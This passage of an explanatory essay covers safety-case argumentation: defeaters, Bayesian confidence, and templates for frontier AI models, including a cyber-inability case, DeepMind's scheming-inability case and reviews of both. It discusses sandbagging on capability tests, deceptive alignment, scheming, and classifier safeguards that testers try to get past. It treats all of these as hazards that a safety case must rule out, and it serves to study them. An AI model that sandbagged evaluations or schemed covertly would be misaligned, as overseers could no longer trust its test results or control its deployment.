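Without CSn2, the cross goes on G8. The working group leaves it to expert judgment how much the loss of a claim affects the rest of the argument. In its example, a claim that loses one of its three supporting claims still stands, but with weaker support. In the press argument, however, G9 doesn't make up for the loss of G8, because a gap that has always been there is not tampering and would not trigger the halt. G3 therefore fails, and so does the claim that the press is acceptably safe. The author should then get the cage repaired and redraw the argument, or narrow the claim.

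A reviewer should attach a challenge to the exact part of the argument it disputes. If the inspection took place before fitters replaced the clutch, the report may accurately describe what the inspector saw but give weak support to a claim about the press today. The challenge therefore belongs on the arrow between the report and that claim. When several claims jointly support another, the reviewer has to challenge the strategy between them, adding a strategy if the diagram has none.

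Philosophers call the gap in the cage a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to believe that the claim is false. The old inspection is an undercutting defeater because it removes a reason for thinking the cage is complete, without showing that it is incomplete. The working group gives the example of a driver doing 80 mph, who seems to be breaking the speed limit until someone mentions that the road is private. How the author should respond depends on the type of defeater. A new inspection might answer the undercutting objection, but a real gap has to be closed with a steel plate.

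The standard uses these terms inconsistently, which two of its footnotes acknowledge, saying that the next version will correct it. Its chapter on review defines them as above. Its chapter on drawing challenges calls any challenge from a goal a rebuttal and any challenge from a solution an undercut. Under the drawing chapter's definition, the fitter's photograph rebuts G8 if the reviewer puts CG1 between them, but undercuts G8 if the reviewer connects it directly. Writing out the objection is therefore safer than relying on the label.

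Recording defeaters lets an author pad a safety case in a new way, by raising weak objections just to dismiss them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording the reason for including or dismissing each one, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do. A later reviewer can then check the dismissals, where a biased author has the most to gain.

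### How Assurance 2.0 counters bias

Outside reviewers usually arrive late, when the design is hard to change and the author has been assembling support for months. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, therefore try to counter confirmation bias while the author is still writing. Their method requires every inference to be justified, in CAE by a side-claim. If an early draft has a step that nobody can yet justify, they suggest adding a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here". This side-claim makes the step formally complete, but its lack of supporting evidence reminds everyone of the gap.

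They also require a systematic search for defeaters, recorded in the case much as engineers record hazards in a log. The search ends when the team has dealt with every doubt it identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts can remain if the team has consciously accepted them. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops to find defeaters for their autonomous vehicle templates, with participants from the Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

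A separate team can go further and write a counter-case, an argument that the system is not safe, which is close to what Leveson asked for. The counter-case needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A completely independent team may waste effort on objections that do not apply, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from the original case and challenging its claims. As of 2020, they had not yet evaluated how useful counter-cases were in practice.

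Finally, reviewers ask whether each piece of evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one. The author should ask how often an unsafe system would pass a test, as well as whether a safe one would. A biased author checks only that a safe system would pass.

Take an invented example. Before a test, an engineer thinks a system is as likely to be safe as not, so the probability that it is safe is 0.5. A safe system passes the test 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass:

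P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

The result depends heavily on how unsafe systems perform:

| | Undemanding test | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a safe system passes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance that an unsafe system passes | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Belief in safety after a pass | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim measure | 0.09 | 0.90 |

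Passing the easy test is almost no evidence that the system is safe, even though safe systems pass it very often. A failure would be more informative, since it would lower the engineer's belief that the system is safe from 0.5 to 0.2.

The last row is one of several "confirmation measures" that philosophers have proposed for the weight of evidence. For evidence *e* and claim *c*, it is:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

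It is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim. Unlike the engineer's final belief, it does not depend on the starting probability.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating it. They think rough judgments such as "low" and "high" bring most of the benefit, because the engineer still has to consider the opposite claim. In one of their examples, the evidence is a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will do that eventually if nobody counts the failures. The report is useful only if it can support the stricter claim that the system passed N tests in a row and had no other failures.

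### Can a reviewer calculate overall confidence?

A reviewer can assign a probability to every claim and combine them, but small doubts add up. Suppose a conclusion follows from ten claims, and the reviewer is 99% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Without assuming independence, the reviewer can be sure only that the probability is at least 0.90, because in the worst case the ten doubts of 0.01 never overlap and add up to 0.10. With a hundred such claims, the probability is about 0.37 if they are independent, and the worst-case lower bound is zero.

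This arithmetic assumes that the conclusion follows from the claims. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding up doubts as a cautious rule for steps that are not deductive, but the total is too low unless it includes the doubt about the step itself. For example, if the hazard list is incomplete, the conclusion could be false even if all ten claims were certain.

More elaborate methods, which try to quantify confidence in the argument, have performed poorly when tested. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 of them. Five used Bayesian networks, which model how probabilities depend on each other, and five used Dempster–Shafer theory or similar methods, which represent ignorance separately from disbelief. Graydon and Holloway slightly altered the inventors' published examples and found that all 12 methods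 could produce implausible results. The inventors had usually supported their methods with a single example that gave a sensible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a check against historical cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they use Bayesian networks only for individual steps and judge separately whether the argument is sound. This avoids some of the problems, but the reviewer still has to supply the probabilities. A calculated figure is probably most useful for finding the claims that most affect the conclusion, and a poor basis for approving a system.

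### What researchers have tested

Software can do some of the checking. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, translate an Assurance 2.0 case into logical rules, and a program then looks for contradictions and claims it cannot prove. They illustrate such flaws with an argument that Tim is a safe driver. A testimonial might praise his driving but mention a minor accident, which contradicts the claim that he has never had one. The case also omits the condition of his car. They have applied the method to an open-source drone and to avionics and nuclear systems, which shows that it can handle realistic cases, but not that it finds more flaws than a careful reviewer would.

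Language models can suggest defeaters without this translation. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls such tools promising but limited in coverage and still reliant on human judgment. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) found no earlier work that used language models to review a whole assurance case, and tried it by giving the models formal rules for GSN. Much of the earlier research used GPT-4 Turbo, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the limits it found may be out of date. More defeaters are not necessarily better, since someone has to separate the serious ones from the rest. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) tries to automate this sorting.

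Finding flaws in a safety argument may not prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues note that proponents claim many benefits for safety cases, but that for most safety activities nobody has established whether they work or justify their cost. We therefore lack evidence that a GSN or CAE diagram makes a system safer. The Nimrod investigation doesn't settle the question, because investigators can show that a bad safety case failed to prevent a crash but cannot count the crashes that good ones prevented.

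## How to diagram a safety case for a frontier AI model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen proposed in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* that developers should write safety cases for these models, and described four kinds of argument they could use. An inability argument claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument claims that the safeguards prevent the model from causing it. A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers that the developer has reason to trust.

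Later that year, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched an inability argument for a widely available model. They divided the main claim into "red lines", dangerous capabilities that the model must not have, each with evidence that the model lacks it. They offered the sketch only as an illustration and did not claim that a case built this way would be sound. Arthur Goemans and colleagues then worked out one such argument in detail in *Safety case template for frontier AI*.

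### From the top claim to a test score

The template covers the risk that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. A complete safety case would need similar branches for other dangers, such as biological weapons, and a claim that the combined risk is acceptable.

This simplified outline keeps the authors' numbers for claims and evidence. An "x" marks a side-claim.

```
C1.1  Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk
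  Decomposition by kind of attack
      C2.x  Every attack is either conventional or novel
    C2.1  Model would not help attackers use conventional attacks,
          even without safeguards
      Decomposition by risk model
          C3.x  The chosen risk models are adequate
        C3.1  Model cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice
              level in attacking critical national infrastructure
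          Substitution: proxy tasks for real attacks
              C4.x  The tasks and pass marks are adequate
            C4.1  Model cannot do this on vulnerability-finding tasks
              Decomposition by test method
                  C6.x  The test methods are adequate
                C6    Model cannot do this in automated tests with
                      human oversight
                  Substitution: test score for capability
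                      C7.x  Testers drew out the model's full ability
                    C7.1  Model scored no higher than an apprentice
                      E7.1  Test result and independent review
            C4.2  Model cannot do this on vulnerability-exploiting tasks
    C2.2  Model poses no risk of novel attacks
      E2.1  Evidence of adequate monitoring
      E2.2  Procedure for revising the safety case
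      E2.3  Procedure for taking the model offline
```

A risk model is a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated help from the AI. They reason that if the AI can't help a novice with a basic attack, it is unlikely to be dangerous under the other risk models. This inference is less reliable for an AI than for a person, since an AI may do some expert tasks well and fail at easier ones. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may need their help to choose the right risk models.

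The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a test system and find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to grade, but the results matter only if they predict success in real attacks. To set a pass mark, the developer needs to know how novices and apprentices perform without the model. Experiments can measure this, though volunteers may lack a criminal's motivation. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model performs badly on, so the authors recommend outside validation.

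Suppose apprentices average 40% on the exercises and the model scores 25%. This establishes C7.1, but the model might have scored 45% with better tools or training. C7.x therefore requires evidence that the testers tried hard enough to raise the score. They might give the model a web browser, connect it to software that lets it work through long tasks, and fine-tune it on examples, stopping only when further effort brings little improvement. A hostile government could still raise the score further by training the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities, so the template sets the pass mark low enough to leave a margin.

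C7.x also has to rule out sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024 the authors thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of this, and treated fine-tuning as the main evidence against it. They were less sure whether anyone had found all the risk models or run enough kinds of test, and they describe this uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

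### When the model has the capability

Because C2.1 includes the words "even without safeguards", it becomes false once the underlying model can give attackers serious help, however tightly the developer restricts access.

Anthropic's recent models have probably passed that point. When it announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". The two share the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and released Fable more widely with the safeguards on. In the system card for version 5.1, Anthropic reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater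 uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The author of a safety case for such a model has to replace C2.1 with claims about safeguards. CyberScoop discussed the possibility that Fable 5 would draw its cybersecurity and biology answers from an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An argument for that arrangement might look like this (the outline is an illustration, not Anthropic's own argument):

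```
C1  Public access to the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk
  Decomposition by route to the capability
      W1  Attackers have no other route
    C2  Classifiers divert harmful requests to the weaker model
    C3  The weaker model cannot give attackers significant help
    C4  Attackers cannot get access to the unrestricted version
```

C3 is still an inability claim, but about a different model. It may be hard to support, because CyberScoop described the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.8 as impressive. C2 requires a new kind of evidence, such as the results of skilled testers trying to get past the classifiers. Anthropic said its classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, which suggests cautious settings but is not evidence that the classifiers catch harmful ones.

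### Attacks that nobody has seen before

The other half of the template, C2.2, rests directly on three items of evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, object that this leaves out the argument, which they consider a core part of the notation.

The objection is weak as a point about notation, because GSN and basic CAE both allow a claim to rest directly on evidence. The real problem is that nobody has justified the inference from the evidence to C2.2. Monitoring and emergency procedures may be good evidence that the developer would respond to a novel attack, but C2.2 is the much stronger claim that the model poses no risk of one.

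Goemans and colleagues chose this evidence because developers can't write tests for attacks that nobody has invented, and so have to watch for them after release. They also recorded two defeaters: harm might spread faster than the developer can react, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They presented the template as a proof of concept and left these doubts to be resolved in a full safety case. Their defence of the evidence is fair, but C2.2 should still be a weaker claim.

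Barrett, Fox and colleagues had already redrawn this branch using Assurance 2.0 in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). In their hypothetical version, the developer detects a new type of attack and takes the model offline within seven days. One supporting claim is that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, and another is that the developer shuts the model down within a day of the safety claim becoming false. A side-claim is that no delays occur between the steps.

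A separate claim is that the damage would not exceed $1 billion over seven days, on the grounds that no earlier novel attack had cost more in the seven days after its detection. This leaves out any damage an attacker does before detection. It also assumes that attacks using AI will resemble earlier ones. A reviewer can now challenge these assumptions individually, which was difficult with the original C2.2.

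Barrett and colleagues looked most closely at a defeater for the one-day detection claim. Attackers try to avoid detection, and have sometimes exploited vulnerabilities for long periods before anyone noticed. They thought this objection would quite likely stand, and that the case would fail if the objection was serious and nobody could resolve it. To try out the rest of the method, they assumed that only a minor doubt about detection speed remained, set it aside, and weighed the evidence that monitoring could detect attacks at all. This assumption was generous because the claim is about speed.

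They then considered how much a second source of evidence would add. The developer might analyse criminals' online chat groups and also receive intelligence from other companies' security teams. For a claim *C* and items of evidence *E*₁ and *E*₂, the second item multiplies confidence by:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

For example, suppose the chat groups give an engineer 60% confidence that monitoring works. The other companies' data would look reassuring 90% of the time if monitoring works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of reassuring data is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and seeing it raises the engineer's confidence to 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.66, or about 82%. If the companies only repeat what they read in the same chat groups, their data will look reassuring whether or not monitoring works, so it shouldn't change the engineer's confidence.

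Assurance 2.0 does not specify how much confidence is enough, or where the probabilities should come from. Barrett and colleagues think this is because the answer depends on the system. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have standards that match the required rigour to the danger, but developers of frontier AI have to decide for themselves.

The authors also calculated that a fragment with seven independent components needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach about 95% overall, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that executives would switch off a profitable model on time. The authors asked 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, in the roles of different experts, to estimate such probabilities. The panel gave a 67% chance that developers' incentives against shutdown would undermine the template's argument. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but instances of one model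 can easily share the same mistake.

### Arguing from development onwards

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of the checks. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

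The criticism applies more to development than to what happens after release. The cyber template covers monitoring, revision and shutdown but includes almost nothing about how the developer made the model. Goemans and colleagues chose to focus on deployment decisions and acknowledged that earlier ones matter too. The omission is less serious in an inability argument, because a model that really can't cause the harm is safe however its developer trained it. If the argument depends on the model's training or safeguards, the author has to explain how the developer built them and why they should keep working.

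Feakins and colleagues offer a GSN argument as an alternative. It covers two hazards: that the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. In outline:

```
Frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact
  CBRN capabilities are controlled
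    during development   [evidence]
    at deployment        [evidence]
    after deployment     [evidence]
  Deceptive alignment is controlled
    during development   [evidence]
    at deployment        [evidence]
    after deployment     [evidence]
```

They also give a short example of the risk assessment behind the CBRN branch. The training data is too large for the developer to remove every dangerous fact, so the developer trains the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Someone responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains.

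The diagram is more useful for deciding what to include than for deciding how much is enough. It covers two hazards, which Feakins and colleagues say they chose from many, and controlling those two does not establish that the system won't cause a catastrophe. Their evidence comes from published research, so a developer would need to replace it with results for its own model.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that AI safety cases use, and provides templates and four reusable patterns. One pattern deals with model updates, which a company that builds on someone else's model may not control. Another is for systems whose answers nobody can mark as simply right or wrong. Whoever writes the safety case can argue instead that the system is no riskier than whatever it replaces. The weakness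 of this comparison, as Lee and colleagues note, is that often nobody formally certified the old system either.

### A published diagram and an attempt to reuse it

Google DeepMind published a safety case with a CAE diagram in 2025, as part of a paper on tests of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The case is about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Let *H* mean that the model causes severe harm, *S* that it is as good at stealth as the best humans, and *A* that it has basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's argument is:

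1. H → (S ∧ A)
2. ¬S ∨ ¬A
3. Therefore ¬H

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Stephen Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months examining whether the premises were true, and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

DeepMind supported the first premise by analogy with its staff. It argued that oversight has historically prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model would need comparable stealth. The reviewers found no worked examples or data behind this, and offered two counterexamples that didn't involve stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the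 reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is a serious problem for the premise.

For the second premise, the reviewers judged DeepMind's tests moderately good evidence that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also found undefined terms, missing side-claims and unresolved defeaters. They praised DeepMind for publishing such an explicit argument, but could not tell whether the argument had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was only research.

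In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) then tested whether a customer could use DeepMind's case. They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people, and imagined that it wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write software. Team members played the safety experts and the decision-maker over 12 weeks.

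DeepMind's case was little help because it assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues argue that this assumption makes it partly a control argument. The case also covered only severe harm, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team could not make a case for general use of the model, so it narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for product developers and added controls on the code and the robots. Even then, it did not approve deployment, and the decision became whether to invest in developing the controls and collecting evidence. The revised case still listed 18 defeaters, many of them unresolved.

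The team attributes these changes to its method, which requires the decision-maker to show that they understand the argument. The exercise had no comparison group, so an ordinary review might have led to the same result. It also illustrates a practical problem for companies that build on frontier models. The team knows of no developer that supplies a safety case its customers can build into their own, as suppliers of safety-critical components do in other industries. The team also expects that inability arguments will no longer work for the most capable models.

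### Who uses safety cases, and should they?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, according to Feakins and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) started a research programme on them in 2024 and has helped write several templates, but it does not license models. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards that lead to safety requirements in other industries.

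DeepMind's scheming case is a diagram with accompanying text, while Anthropic has moved towards written risk reports. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's policy, the first report under version 3 is 104 pages long and organised by type of catastrophe. The report informs the decision to release a model but does not automatically block the release.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that writing a safety case distorts researchers' thinking because it puts them in the position of arguing that their model is safe. He thinks commercial pressure makes this worse, because the company probably wouldn't stop if the argument failed. He proposes a risk report instead, which would collect the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents and broken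 commitments, for outsiders to review.

Greenblatt also gives the main counterargument. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for it. If the public hears only that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, development will continue. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a lack of evidence counts against release. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear this burden, but expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that criticism would be enough to stop them. Greenblatt would let developers include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

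Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already includes evidence about risks gathered throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing the "paper safety" that safety engineers have long warned about. This answers the complaint about what a safety case contains, but not the complaint about incentives, which depends on whether anyone can refuse permission. A nuclear regulator can refuse it when a safety case is poor, whereas a frontier AI developer mostly judges its own safety case.
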